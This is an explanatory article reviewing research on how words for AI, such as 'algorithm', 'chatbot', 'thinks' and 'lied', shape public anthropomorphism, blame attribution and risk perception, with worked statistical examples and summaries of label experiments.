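# How Everyday Words for Computers and AI Affect Anthropomorphism and Risk Perception

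## What do framing, anthropomorphism and risk perception mean?

People describe computers with words they otherwise use for each other. A program "thinks", a chatbot "hallucinates" when it produces a false statement, and companies sell "assistants". Psychologists, linguists and communication researchers have studied whether this vocabulary changes what the public believes about artificial intelligence (AI): what a system can do by itself, who is responsible for its mistakes, whether it has feelings that matter, and how dangerous it is. Their work builds on older ideas, chiefly framing, anthropomorphism and risk perception, each with its own literature and disputes.

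Suppose a company's chatbot gives a customer a wrong answer about refunds. One newspaper writes that "the chatbot lied to a customer". Another writes that "the company's program printed a false answer". Both are describing the same text. A reader of the first might conclude that the system knew the truth and meant to deceive, and perhaps that it will do so again. A reader of the second might think instead that the company failed to check its product. The two readers could differ in all, some or none of their beliefs about the system's intentions, who is to blame and how likely it is to happen again.

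### Framing effects

A framing effect occurs when people judge the same facts differently because the facts are described differently. *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) reports the best-known demonstration, in which students chose between two programs to fight a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving all 600, and 72 percent took the certain option. Another group of 155 saw the same two options described in terms of deaths, with 400 people dying for certain or a one-in-three chance that nobody would die. Only 22 percent of this group took the certain option.

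Even in this textbook case, the framing effect depends on details of wording that a casual reader would skip. For example, "200 people will be saved" leaves the other 400 unmentioned. In *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, DeKay and Dou (2024) tested 81 variants and found that the usual pattern could grow, vanish or reverse, depending on whether the options described the good part of the outcome, the bad part or both. In a later experiment with 1,697 people, DeKay (2026) still found framing effects when the descriptions were matched and complete.

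Researchers use the word "framing" for two things. *Equivalence and emphasis frames* (Brugman, 2025) distinguishes equivalence frames, which put the same information in logically equivalent ways, from emphasis frames, which stress different sides of an issue, such as the moral or the economic consequences of poverty. About nine in ten frames in political communication experiments have been emphasis frames. *The End of Framing as we Know it* (Cacciatore, Scheufele and Iyengar, 2016) argues that the two should be kept strictly apart, because if an experimenter changes which facts people receive, a shift in opinion may be ordinary persuasion by better or worse arguments rather than an effect of the wording.

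The two newspaper sentences about the refund are not equivalent in Brugman's sense. Lying requires intent to deceive, so a person can accept that the program printed a false answer and still deny that it lied. A reader who infers intent from "lied" has understood the word correctly. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (Petersen and Almor, 2025) offers a closer match, in which either doctors saved lives by using a scanning AI or the scanning AI saved lives by enabling doctors to find cancers early. Much of the research on AI vocabulary falls between these two cases, so it is worth checking each time how far the different wordings describe the same facts.

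Logically equivalent wordings can convey different information, because speakers do not choose them at random. In *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) give the example of a measuring cup with water at the halfway line. People are more likely to call it "half empty" if it was full before, so a listener who hears "half empty" learns something about the cup's history. They note that the choice between active and passive sentences conveys information in a similar way. A reader who grows warier after seeing "the chatbot lied" may be reasoning sensibly that the journalist had grounds for the verb, so a framing effect does not prove that the audience is irrational.

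### Anthropomorphism

Anthropomorphism means that an observer attributes human traits, such as intentions or feelings, to something that is not human. Phillips and de Visser (2026), in *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, complain that robotics researchers often use the same word for a property of the machine, how closely its makers have imitated a person. Either can occur without the other. People attribute intentions to machines that nobody designed to look human, and some robots with carefully built faces don't prompt people to do so.

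Anthropomorphic design and anthropomorphic language also need to be separated. Anthropomorphic design means the human-like features that makers build into a system, such as a name, a voice or a chatbot's use of "I". Anthropomorphic language is how journalists, companies and users describe the system in human terms, as in "the AI decided". A chatbot's users encounter both, while people who only read about it in the news encounter just the language. The two can overlap. When a company markets an "AI companion", that name is both part of the product and a description of it, and Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that the name already presents the system as a social partner. Neither the design nor the language is anthropomorphism itself, since someone can read "the AI decided" without attributing human qualities to the AI.

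Why do people do it at all? Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007), in *On seeing human*, set out a three-factor theory of when people anthropomorphize and when they do not:

- **Elicited agent knowledge:** how easily knowledge about humans comes to mind and how well it seems to fit. People know themselves far better than they know any machine, and a face or a voice brings that knowledge up.
- **Effectance motivation:** the wish to understand and predict what a thing will do, which is stronger when the thing behaves erratically.
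- **Sociality motivation:** the wish for company. Phillips and de Visser cite a study in which people who felt more cut off from others described pets as more thoughtful and sympathetic.

Human words for AI would presumably work through elicited agent knowledge, by calling up what a reader knows about people. Effectance suggests that novices should be most open to these words, because someone who doesn't know how a chatbot works has more use for a human model of it than an engineer does. Petersen and Almor therefore expected wording to sway novices more than experienced users.

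The philosopher Daniel Dennett uses the term "intentional stance" for treating a system as if it had beliefs and goals because that is the easiest way to predict what it will do. Freire and colleagues repeat his example of a chess program. Saying that the program "wants" to protect its queen is quicker than tracing its calculations, and a player can say this without making any claim about what goes on inside the machine. Because human verbs like "wants" may be only shorthand, counting them in people's speech does not measure what people believe. Researchers have to ask about those beliefs separately.

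Human-like output can also give people the impression that a system has a mind, even when no one has described it in human terms. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a chatbot that worked largely by turning users' typed remarks back into questions, and users credited it with understanding. The ELIZA effect is the tendency to read more understanding, empathy or intelligence into a program than its mechanisms justify. Today's chatbots are far more fluent than ELIZA. They run on large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text. Freire and colleagues suggest that knowing one is talking to a computer may not be enough to prevent the impression of a mind. Participants in experiments today will often already have such impressions, so rewording a single sentence may have little further effect.

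### Perceived minds and perceived risks

"Human traits" is a vague phrase, and psychologists have tried to make it more precise by studying mind perception, which is how people judge another being's mental capacities. According to Science News' *Two dimensions of mind perception*, Heather Gray of Harvard University and her colleagues surveyed 2,399 people online, who compared pairs of characters on one of 18 capacities, such as which was better able to feel something. The answers fell along two dimensions, agency and experience. Agency included self-control, planning, memory, communication and thought, while experience included hunger, fear, pain, rage and joy. For example, people may see a robot as able to form complex goals but hardly able to feel pain, and a baby as the reverse (Theriault and Young, 2014).

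Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, call it premature to conclude that people see mental life as having just two parts, agency and experience, because comparing characters with one another may show only how people tell beings apart. The distinction is still useful for AI. Intentions and blame fit most naturally with agency, while moral status, which means mattering for one's own sake and so being able to be wronged, is more often tied to experience. A word such as "decides" could lead people to attribute more agency to a system without attributing more experience to it, and an experiment that asks only how "human-like" the system seems would miss the difference.

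Risk perception is people's own judgment of how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, as distinct from the measured risk. One part of this judgment can change without the other. A reader of "the chatbot lied" might expect more false answers without thinking each one any worse. Psychologists of risk have long argued that how dreadful or unfamiliar a hazard feels also counts. In the disease problem, Tversky and Kahneman gave their students the exact probabilities, so the result shows a change in willingness to gamble, not in risk perception in this sense. An experiment on AI wording may likewise change what people choose or support without changing their estimate of the danger.

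### The label, the verb and the metaphor

Wording might affect these beliefs through the label, the noun a writer uses for the system. "AI", "algorithm", "program" and "chatbot" can all refer to the same software, but they bring different examples to mind, from film robots to spreadsheets.

Wording can also imply agency through the verb and its grammatical subject. Linguists have long held that the subject of a transitive verb (a verb with an object, like "break" in "she broke the window") tends to imply will, awareness and causal power. Petersen and Almor describe an experiment by Caitlin Fausey and Lera Boroditsky that did not involve AI. Participants read about a Mrs. Smith who reached for a napkin, and a candle that fell and set a tablecloth alight. Those who read that she "toppled the candle" blamed her more, and held her liable for more of the cost, than those who read that "the candle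 toppled". Agentive framing uses the same grammar to present a machine as the doer, as in "the AI saved lives". The choice of verb also matters, since "the program lied" implies much more than "the program printed", even though the subject is the same.

A metaphor describes one thing as another and transfers some of people's expectations from the second to the first. Freire and colleagues contrast calling the language model GPT-4 a "library", which draws attention to the human writing it depends on, with calling it a "junior scientist", which suggests understanding and initiative. Brugman classifies metaphors as emphasis frames. That seems right, because each of these metaphors emphasizes some features of the system and hides others.

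The routes overlap. "Assistant" is both a label and a metaphor, and "hallucinate" is both a verb and a metaphor. The two newspaper sentences differ in label, verb and whether they mention the company. If readers judged them differently, nobody could tell which change was responsible, which is why a good experiment changes one thing at a time.

### How to read the experiments

Random assignment means that chance decides which version each participant reads. Without it, a link between human words and beliefs about AI could run either way, because people who already think that chatbots have minds may be the ones who say "it thinks". Random assignment leaves only chance differences between the groups beforehand, and researchers can use statistics to estimate how large a difference in results chance alone would produce.

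A main effect is the average difference that one factor makes. An interaction means that this difference depends on another factor. Suppose novices give an AI 60 points of blame out of 100 when it is the subject of the sentence and 40 when it appears as a tool, while experts give 40 both times. With equal numbers of each, the main effect of wording is 10 points, although neither group has a 10-point effect. The interaction is the difference between the 20-point effect for novices and the zero effect for experts. If experts had instead given 20 points less blame when the AI was the subject, the main effect would be zero even though the wording affected both groups. A significant effect in one group but not the other does not establish an interaction; researchers have to test the difference between the two effects directly.

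By convention, a result is statistically significant when data at least as extreme as those observed would occur less than 5 percent of the time if the wording had no effect. A non-significant result may mean that the wording had no effect, or that the study was too small or too noisy to detect one.

A Bayes factor can help to tell these apart. It gives the number of times better the data fit one hypothesis than another. Take an invented experiment in which 80 people read about a chatbot's error with human verbs and 80 read about it without, and then rate the chatbot's blame from 0 to 100. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 25, the difference between the two averages has a standard error, its typical chance variation, of about 4 points. The human-verb group comes out 2 points higher. Compare the hypothesis that wording does nothing with the rival that it adds 10 points. The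 result lies half a standard error from 0 and two standard errors from 10, and the heights of the bell curve at those distances, relative to its peak, are 0.882 and 0.135:

Bayes factor for "no effect" = 0.882 / 0.135 ≈ 6.5

The data fit "no effect" about six and a half times better than the alternative. Someone who began with even odds between the two hypotheses should now give "no effect" a probability of about 87 percent. With only 20 people in each group, the standard error would have been about 8 points, and the same 2-point difference would have favored "no effect" by a factor of about 1.6, which is very little evidence. Both results would have been non-significant in a conventional test.

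Many researchers treat a factor above 3 as moderate evidence, above 10 as strong, and between one third and 3 as inconclusive. Papers may report the ratio in either direction, so 6.5 in favor of no effect is the same finding as 0.15 in favor of an effect. The factor also depends on the rival hypothesis. If the rival is an effect of 3 points instead of 10, the larger experiment gives a factor of about 0.9, which cannot distinguish a small effect from none. Researchers usually test against a range of possible effects, and a range that includes implausibly large ones will make "no effect" look better supported than it should.

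## Where did human words for computers come from, and how common are they?

From the seventeenth century, the English word "computer" meant a person who did calculations, and observatories and armies employed computers well into the twentieth. During the Second World War, women at the University of Pennsylvania worked as computers, calculating firing tables for artillery. Six of them later programmed ENIAC, an electronic machine the US Army had paid for to speed up the same work. By 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing was writing "human computer" when he meant a person, and today hardly anyone thinks of a person when they hear the word "computer".

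Engineers borrowed the word "memory" from the name of a human ability. In a 1945 write-up of the design for ENIAC's successor, the mathematician John von Neumann called the part that held numbers and instructions the memory and compared the components to neurons. Charles Babbage had used a plainer word, "store", for the corresponding part of his nineteenth-century Analytical Engine, and British engineers long preferred it. Newspapers went further and wrote of "electronic brains", a term the physicist Douglas Hartree called misleading in a 1946 letter to *The Times*. "Virus" came into use in the 1980s, when the computer scientist Fred Cohen applied it to programs that copy themselves into other programs. The word compares software to a living thing but not to a human, so it is not strictly anthropomorphic.

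Fiction had already introduced the idea of a thinking machine. The linguist Emily Bender gives several examples in her encyclopedia entry (Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*). "Robot" comes from Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, whose robots are artificial biological beings. In 1946, when few of his readers can have seen a real computer, Murray Leinster published a short story in which one becomes sentient.

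The name "artificial intelligence" dates from 1955, when John McCarthy and three colleagues used it in a proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, point out that the organizers set out to solve "problems now reserved for humans", so the comparison with people was there from the start. McCarthy later wrote that he chose the name partly to keep his distance from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, and from its leading figure, Norbert Wiener.

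Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who were then writing a program that proved theorems in logic, preferred the name "complex information processing". Language Log's *"Basically pleasant bureaucrat" vs. "Sexy murder poet"* (2026) reprints their explanation that a complex process consists of very many different subprocesses, each of which may be simple, and that the complexity comes entirely from the pattern in which they operate. The statistician Cosma Shalizi thinks there would be far fewer myths about the field if this name had been adopted. He may be right, but Newell and Simon's own list of what it covered included "learning" and "problem solving", so some of the human vocabulary would have entered the field anyway.

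### Wishful mnemonics

Programmers also have to name the parts of their programs. A computer runs a procedure the same way whether it is called UNDERSTAND or G0034. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, used this pair of names to attack a habit among AI researchers that he called "wishful mnemonics". As Paine (2009) explains in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, they named parts of a program after what they wanted it to do. They then came to believe, because of the names, that the program did it.

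*We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (Bender and Inie, 2026) quotes McDermott's central argument, that a researcher who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND is assuming what he ought to prove, and "may mislead a lot of people, most prominently himself". McDermott proposed renaming the loop G0034 and seeing whether the researcher could still convince anyone that it performed some part of understanding. He held the researcher guilty only "until proven innocent", which leaves open that a program might one day deserve the name.

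Even a modest label could mislead in this way. Paine notes that McDermott spent three pages on "is a", a label that researchers put on links between stored items. An "is a" link might join "canary" to "bird". A person reads this as a statement about canaries and draws obvious conclusions, such as that they probably have wings. But the program stores only a connection between two items, and what it can infer depends on the rest of its code.

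McDermott admitted to making such mistakes himself and concluded that most AI workers were responsible people who knew the pitfalls. He was mainly concerned about researchers fooling themselves. Bender and Inie apply his phrase to company marketing and the news, where they say human wording oversells products and hides the people responsible for them. This broader claim assumes that the words change what readers believe, which Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) call a largely unexamined assumption in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*

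### When a metaphor becomes an ordinary word

The word "memory" was first applied to computers as a metaphor, and this use has since become a second ordinary meaning. A customer who asks how much memory a laptop has expects an answer in gigabytes, and most people who use the word this way have no theory of machine minds. The psychologists Brian Bowdle and Dedre Gentner call this shift from metaphor to ordinary meaning the career of metaphor. On their account, people understand a new metaphor by working out what the two things have in common. After enough repetitions, the word acquires a meaning of its own, and people can understand it without making the comparison.

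Linguists in the tradition of George Lakoff and Mark Johnson study whole families of related metaphors. Making Science Public's *Metaphors for AI* gives their standard example, that people "attack" positions and "defend" arguments because they think of argument as a kind of war. Similarly, "memory" belongs to a family of expressions that describe a computer as a mind or a body, such as "reading" a file or "going to sleep".

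Two accounts suggest different answers to whether worn-out metaphors of this kind still have human associations. *AnthroScore* (Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues, 2024) cites Lakoff and Johnson for the view that repetition makes a metaphor seem self-evident, so people stop noticing it. If so, an old metaphor could be more influential than a new one because people no longer question it. Bowdle and Gentner's account suggests that the human meaning should matter less once people no longer need it to understand the word. "Memory" seems to fit their account better, since few people expect a laptop to have feelings about the past. But this is only one example, and other words may keep more of their human sense.

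Whether a term seems anthropomorphic may also depend on the reader. In *Exploring Supervised Approaches to the Detection of Anthropomorphic Language*, Shardlow, Williams and colleagues (2025) give the example of "machine learning". To an expert it means building a statistical model from patterns in data, while a newcomer may think the machine learns as a person does. They present this difference as plausible but did not measure it.

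Travis LaCroix, Fintan Mallory and Sasha Luccioni explain the same ambiguity less charitably in a 2026 paper whose abstract Language Log reprints. They argue that words such as "agent", "alignment" and "introspection" have both a narrow technical definition and an everyday meaning. People who promote AI can benefit from the everyday meaning and fall back on the technical one when somebody objects, which the three call "glosslighting". The ambiguity is easy to confirm, but intent to exploit it is harder to show, since a researcher who says "agent" may just be using the word that colleagues use.

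### Measuring how often people use human words

Cheng and colleagues built AnthroScore to measure how much a text describes a system as if it were a person, because reading thousands of texts by hand is slow and a fixed list of suspicious words would miss many cases. The measure relies on English speakers using "he" and "she" for people and "it" for most things. The researchers hide the words that name the system in a sentence and use a language model, RoBERTa, to estimate how well different pronouns fit the gap. If "he" or "she" fits better than "it", the rest of the sentence describes the system much as a writer would describe a person.

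AnthroScore = log [ P("he" or "she") / P("it") ]

Here P is the probability that RoBERTa assigns to those words in the gap, and the logarithm is natural. A score of 0 means the human and non-human pronouns are equally likely. At a score of 1, the human pronouns are about 2.7 times as likely as the non-human ones.

As an invented example, suppose the first two words of "The model struggles with long sentences" are hidden, and RoBERTa gives "he" a probability of 0.18, "she" 0.06 and "it" 0.08. The human pronouns total 0.24, three times the probability of "it", so the score is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. For "The model consists of twelve layers", suppose "he" and "she" get 0.001 each and "it" gets 0.40. The ratio is 0.005 and the score is about −5.3. A text made up of these two sentences would average −2.1, even though the human pronouns are more likely than "it" in the first sentence.

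Average scores in real text are also well below zero. In a random sample of sentences, the mean was −3.28, meaning "it" was about 27 times as likely as the human pronouns. Cheng and colleagues scored the abstracts of about 600,000 computer science and statistics papers and 55,000 papers from the archive of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). They also scored the headlines of nearly 14,000 news articles that cited papers in the larger set. Scores in the abstracts rose between 2007 and 2023, and papers on language models scored higher than other papers. News headlines scored higher than abstracts, but their scores did not rise significantly over time.

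To compare the score with human judgment, two of the researchers labeled 400 sentences without seeing the scores. The sentences they judged anthropomorphic were significantly more likely to score above average. But individual results can be strange, because the score depends on which pronoun suits the sentence, regardless of what is said about the system. For example, a sentence denying that language models think scores high, while one about AI models that can mimic human cognition scores low. The verbs most typical of high-scoring sentences include "decide" and "deceive", but also "need" and "require".

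To make the measure easier to interpret, Ibrahim and Cheng (Myra Cheng worked on both papers) counted an abstract as anthropomorphic if at least one sentence in it scored above 0. Among 158,847 computer science papers that mentioned a system, network or model, the share rose from 34 percent in January 2023 to 40 percent in December 2024. Among papers on large language models, it rose from just over 40 percent to 48 percent, so the overall rise cannot be due only to more people writing about chatbots. In the ACL archive, the share rose from 5 percent in 2007 to 11 percent in 2022.

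The percentages are less reliable than the trends. The rate in computer science can hardly have risen from 11 to 34 percent within weeks, and Cheng and colleagues had found language research among the most anthropomorphic fields. The choice of papers and search terms probably explains much of the gap. Within the ACL archive, papers on interpretability (the study of how models work inside), ethics and dialogue systems had the highest rates, and older topics such as syntax had some of the lowest.

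### Human labels and mental verbs

Other researchers have had people read the texts. In a small early count, Shardlow and Przybyła, in *Deanthropomorphising NLP* (2022), found anthropomorphic terms in 32 of 81 papers about language models. They classed "we trained the model" as not anthropomorphic, "the model learnt" as ambiguous because "learnt" has an accepted technical meaning, and "the model understands" as explicitly anthropomorphic.

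Shardlow and colleagues then applied this scale to about 600 ACL abstracts from 2022 and 49 news articles from 2023, taken from BBC News, the *New York Times* and the *Register*. Two student annotators read each document and labeled every sentence that made a claim, and an academic settled their disagreements. Of the news articles, 88 percent contained some anthropomorphic wording, but only 7.3 percent of their claims were explicitly anthropomorphic. Another 17.2 percent were ambiguous, and the rest were neither. In the research abstracts, 2.9 percent of claims were explicitly anthropomorphic.

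The news results can be reported per claim or per article, and both are correct but give very different impressions. The articles had about 15 claims each, so even a modest rate of anthropomorphic wording per claim will leave few articles without any. Abstracts had about six claims each, and 64 percent of them contained some anthropomorphic wording by the paper's counts, though its summary gives 74 percent. Part of the difference between news and research therefore comes from length. Ibrahim and Cheng's measure has the same weakness, because a longer abstract has more chances to contain one high-scoring sentence.

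AnthroScore's correlation with these labels for the degree of anthropomorphism in each abstract was only 0.19, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The best model that Shardlow and colleagues trained on the labels reached 0.52. Sorting single sentences is also difficult for software. A trained classifier in *Learn, Achieve, Predict, Propose, Forget, Suffer* (2025) reached an accuracy score (F1) of 0.564 out of 1. Still, when Shardlow and colleagues ran their model over 44,870 abstracts from 1991 to 2023, the predicted degree of anthropomorphism increased at every conference they examined. AnthroScore also shows an increase. Because the two measures often disagree about single texts, their agreement here makes the increase more believable, though changes in what researchers study could account for some of it.

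The clearest evidence that such language is not everywhere comes from Iowa State University. Jo Mackiewicz, Jeanine Aune and two colleagues expected to find many cases when they searched News on the Web, a collection of more than 20 billion words of news from 20 countries, for "AI" and "ChatGPT" together with mental verbs such as "learns", "knows", "understands" and "needs". *Iowa State University researchers dive into language that humanizes AI systems* (Draisey, 2026) reports that these pairings were less frequent than earlier research and opinion pieces had suggested, and that many were not humanizing in context. For example, "AI means" usually introduces a consequence, as in "AI means fewer jobs".

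This conflicts with the 88 percent less than it seems to, because Mackiewicz and Aune looked only for one kind of verb next to two names. They would not have counted "assistant", "the chatbot replied" or a sentence about some other model, while Shardlow and colleagues could count all of these. Together the two studies suggest that most news articles about AI contain some human wording, but that only a small minority of sentences plainly describe the system as thinking, knowing or feeling.

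### What should count as human wording?

Nanna Inie, Peter Zukerman and Emily Bender looked much more widely, going word by word through news articles, company blogs and research papers. They identified eight categories of anthropomorphic language. Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Inie et al. (2026) on "De-anthropomorphizing 'AI'"*, and Making Science Public summarize them as follows.

| Category | What the wording suggests | Examples |
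|---|---|---|
| Cognizer | The system thinks or knows | "intelligent", "learns", "believes" |
| Products of cognition | It has what thinking or practice gives a person | "skills", "capabilities", "is biased" |
| Emotion | It has feelings | "struggles", "cares" |
| Communication | It takes part in a conversation | "answers", "explains", "suggests" |
| Agent | It acts with a purpose | "helps", "facilitates" |
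| Human role analogy | It does a person's job | "tutor", "assistant" |
| Names and pronouns | It is someone | human names, "who's right?" |
| Biological metaphors | It has a body | "sees", "consumes information" |

The scheme covers many words that a search for mental verbs would miss, including speech verbs and nouns for roles, such as "assistant". Freire and colleagues discuss one example of a speech verb, in the sentence "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France".

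But the categories combine two different complaints. Words such as "believes" and "cares" imply that the system has a mind. Many phrases in the agent category imply very little of a mind, and Bender and Inie object to them mainly because they leave people out. One of their examples is "AI systems need more and more power every year", which does not mention the companies that build the systems and decide how large to make them.

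A count of anthropomorphic language should treat "AI needs data" and "AI wants power" differently. People say that a furnace needs gas without thinking that it has wishes. "Needs" in "AI needs data" likewise states a requirement, and a writer could replace it with "does not work without". In "AI needs rules", the same verb expresses what people ought to do. "Wants" normally attributes a desire. It also changes the meaning of "power", which is probably electricity in "AI needs power" but sounds like control over people in "AI wants power".

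Counting every "needs" will overstate how often writers give AI a mind, but excluding them all will miss sentences that leave out the companies responsible. It would be better to check separately whether each sentence attributes a mental state to the system and whether it leaves out the people responsible. "AI needs data" only leaves out the people, while "AI wants power" does both. "The engineers taught the model to understand German" attributes understanding to the model but names the engineers.

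## Does it matter whether a system is called AI, an algorithm or a chatbot?

Even writers who avoid all mental verbs have to choose a name for the system. The European Commission's ethics guidelines use "algorithms", "AI systems" and "robots", among other terms, for software that makes or supports decisions, while the EU's data protection law uses "automated means". Researchers' terms vary just as much. In many experiments on automated decisions, participants learn almost nothing about the system except its label, so two studies could reach opposite conclusions about public attitudes because one used "algorithm" and the other "AI".

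Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022), in *Look! It’s a Computer Program! It’s an Algorithm! It’s AI!*, suspect that this has already happened. They point to one study in which people preferred a human manager to an "algorithm" for hiring, and another in which people preferred an "AI technology" to a human for university admissions. The studies used similar but not identical tasks and different participants, so comparing them cannot show what effect the term had. Langer and colleagues therefore ran two experiments in which only the term changed.

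### Ten labels without a context

In the first experiment, 397 people, most of them in the United Kingdom, each saw one of ten labels, such as "computer program", "robot" or "machine learning". They learned nothing else about the system, not even its purpose. They then rated statements such as "artificial intelligence has intentions" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

The label people saw explained 44 percent of the variance in their ratings of familiarity and 36 percent for tangibility, which is whether they had a clear picture or shape in mind. It explained 18 percent for perceived competence, 14 percent each for controllability and anthropomorphism, and 11 percent for complexity. At 100 percent, everyone who saw the same label would give the same rating. With ten groups of about 40 people, chance alone would produce roughly 2 percent.

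The two largest effects are hardly surprising, because almost everyone has seen a computer and few people can picture a "decision support system". They also show that the ten labels are not really synonyms, since a computer is a physical object, unlike an algorithm.

"Artificial intelligence" had the highest average rating for anthropomorphism, 2.39, and "computer" the lowest, 1.65. Langer and colleagues had thought that "robot" might also suggest human characteristics, but it averaged 1.90, slightly below "algorithm". The idea that labels remind people of film robots does not explain why "decision support system" came second, at 2.33. Even the average for AI was below the midpoint of 3, so participants on the whole disagreed that AI has a mind of its own, though less firmly than they did about computers. The eight statements covered both agency (intentions, free will) and experience (emotions,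 desires), so the average cannot show which of the two the label affected.

The same people then judged whether the system would do better or worse than a human at thirteen tasks, from predicting the weather to diagnosing mental illness. The label made no significant difference to these judgments. On a five-point scale, the average ratings for the other nine labels were all within 0.14 points of the rating for "AI", while the ratings for the best and worst tasks were 1.8 points apart. Each comparison between labels had a margin of error of about 0.27 points, so the experiment could have missed a small effect but probably not a large one.

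Langer and colleagues suggest that the explicit comparison with a person led participants to think of every system simply as "not a human". A concrete task may also give people better information than the noun for judging a system. Their second experiment fits this idea for one task but not for another.

### Two workplace stories

The second experiment used two short stories that Min Kyung Lee wrote for a 2018 study. In the work assignment story, an algorithm uses data on how often machine parts have broken down to send a factory worker to check one. In the work evaluation story, an algorithm rates a customer service worker by analyzing the content and tone of his recorded calls. Langer and colleagues replaced "algorithm" with one of six labels or with "a manager". Each of 622 people read one version of one story, with about 44 people per version, and rated from 1 to 7 how fair the decision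 was and how much they trusted it.

| Who or what decides | Evaluation: fairness | Evaluation: trust | Assignment: fairness | Assignment: trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A manager | 5.80 | 4.61 | 5.96 | 5.38 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 4.05 | 3.67 | 5.56 | 4.60 |
| Algorithm | 3.74 | 3.06 | 5.73 | 4.73 |
| Automated system | 3.41 | 2.77 | 5.89 | 4.86 |
| Robot | 3.38 | 3.04 | 5.67 | 5.14 |
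| Computer program | 3.15 | 2.66 | 5.91 | 5.28 |
| Artificial intelligence | 3.00 | 2.48 | 5.62 | 4.94 |

Langer and colleagues found that people rated "algorithm" and "sophisticated statistical model" as fairer than "artificial intelligence" in the evaluation story. They report this as an overall difference, but they used the evaluation story as the baseline in their regression, so the figures apply only to that story. In the assignment story, all six labels were within 0.35 points of each other on fairness, and the statistical model was rated lowest. The interaction between label and task was significant for the statistical model on both fairness and trust.

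The evidence for "algorithm" is also weaker than the evidence for "sophisticated statistical model". In the regression for the evaluation story, "algorithm" scored 0.72 points higher than "AI" on fairness, with a standard error of 0.30. That difference is significant on its own but would not be after a standard correction for comparing five labels with "AI", whereas the statistical model's 1.00-point lead would still be significant. However, "sophisticated" is praise, and nobody in the experiment read about a sophisticated algorithm or a sophisticated AI, so the adjective may explain part of that lead.

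The noun mattered for evaluating Chris but hardly at all for assigning him a task. Langer and colleagues tentatively suggest that people who dislike the idea of a machine doing something look more closely at whatever information they have, including the noun. Another possible explanation is that the labels in the assignment story already scored nearly as high as the manager on fairness, so a better-sounding name could do little to raise the score.

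The task and whether a human or a machine performed it affected fairness ratings more than the label did. In the evaluation story, replacing the manager with a machine lowered the rating by 1.75 to 2.80 points, depending on the label, while the best and worst labels were 1.05 points apart. "Artificial intelligence" was rated 2.62 points fairer for assignment than for evaluation.

Ratings of procedural justice did not change significantly with the label. Participants answered seven questions about it, including whether the procedure was free of bias and whether Chris could appeal. Langer and colleagues suspect that label effects averaged out across the questions. That would require a label to raise some answers and lower others. Otherwise, seven questions should detect an effect more reliably than one. Some questions also had little chance of showing an effect, since neither story mentions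 an appeal under any label.

### Would Lee's result have been replicated?

Lee had found that people trusted an algorithm less than a manager to evaluate workers, but she found no significant difference in trust when the algorithm assigned tasks. In Langer and colleagues' study, every label reproduced the result for evaluation, but the result for assignment depended on the label. Trust in a "computer program" to assign tasks was 0.10 points below trust in the manager, and trust in a "robot" was 0.24 points below, but neither gap was significant. The gaps were significant for "artificial intelligence" (0.44), "automated system" (0.51), "algorithm" (0.64) and "sophisticated statistical model" (0.78).

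With the same stories and questions, a team would therefore have reported a successful replication if it had used the term "computer program" and a failed one if it had used "artificial intelligence". Langer and colleagues conclude that researchers should choose their term deliberately, report it, and reuse the original term when they repeat a study, all of which takes little effort.

But Lee's result did not replicate even with the word she had used, "algorithm", so a difference in labels cannot explain this failure. Perhaps the participants differed, attitudes had changed since 2018, or one of the two results was a fluke.

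Dividing the words into successes and failures also exaggerates the differences between them. "Robot" counts as a success and "artificial intelligence" as a failure, but their gaps differ by only 0.20 points, with a standard error of about 0.22, so there is no good evidence that people trusted one more than the other. The gaps for "computer program" and "sophisticated statistical model" differ by 0.68 points, or about three standard errors, so the choice of noun probably did affect trust.

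### Chatbots, computers and robots

Langer and colleagues first posted their paper in August 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Their participants found "artificial intelligence" less familiar than "computer program" or "automated system", which is unlikely to be true today. People who use a chatbot every day can also draw on that experience, so labels might influence them less. The ten-label comparison does not appear to have been directly repeated since ChatGPT's release, so nobody knows which of the differences have lasted.

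In *Effect of wordings on public perception toward Artificial Intelligence*, Ragot and colleagues (2020) collected words related to AI in a study of 705 people, then tested how some of these words affected the anxiety of another 552. People reacted more favorably to "computers" than to "robots" or "new technologies". This agrees with Langer and colleagues' finding that "computer" was the most familiar and most controllable of the ten labels. The preference is only partly a framing effect, though, because the words also refer to different things. A person who worries more about robots than about computers may be thinking of machines that move around and can hit someone.

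Neither of these experiments measured what people do. Chacon, Montecino and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of terminology on use and preference in algorithmic systems*, did so by giving people advice under different labels. In a first study, 115 people chose between human advice and advice from systems with various names, for predicting stock prices and for measuring romantic attraction. In a second, 568 people each saw one label and one task, and the researchers calculated how far they followed the advice:

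Weight of Advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone predicts that a share will cost $100, is advised that it will cost $140, and settles on $110. The weight given to the advice is 10/40, or 0.25. The weight would be 0 if the person ignored the advice and 1 if they adopted it completely.

Chacon and colleagues found that people preferred "algorithm" to "chatbot" and followed an algorithm's advice more, for both stock prices and romantic attraction. This counts against the simple idea that people rely more on a system with a more human-sounding name, since a chatbot is by definition something that talks. People may associate chatbots with small talk or bad customer service, and algorithms with calculation. Langer and colleagues had found that the effect of a label depended on the task, but they compared two ways of managing a worker, so the two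 results do not contradict each other.

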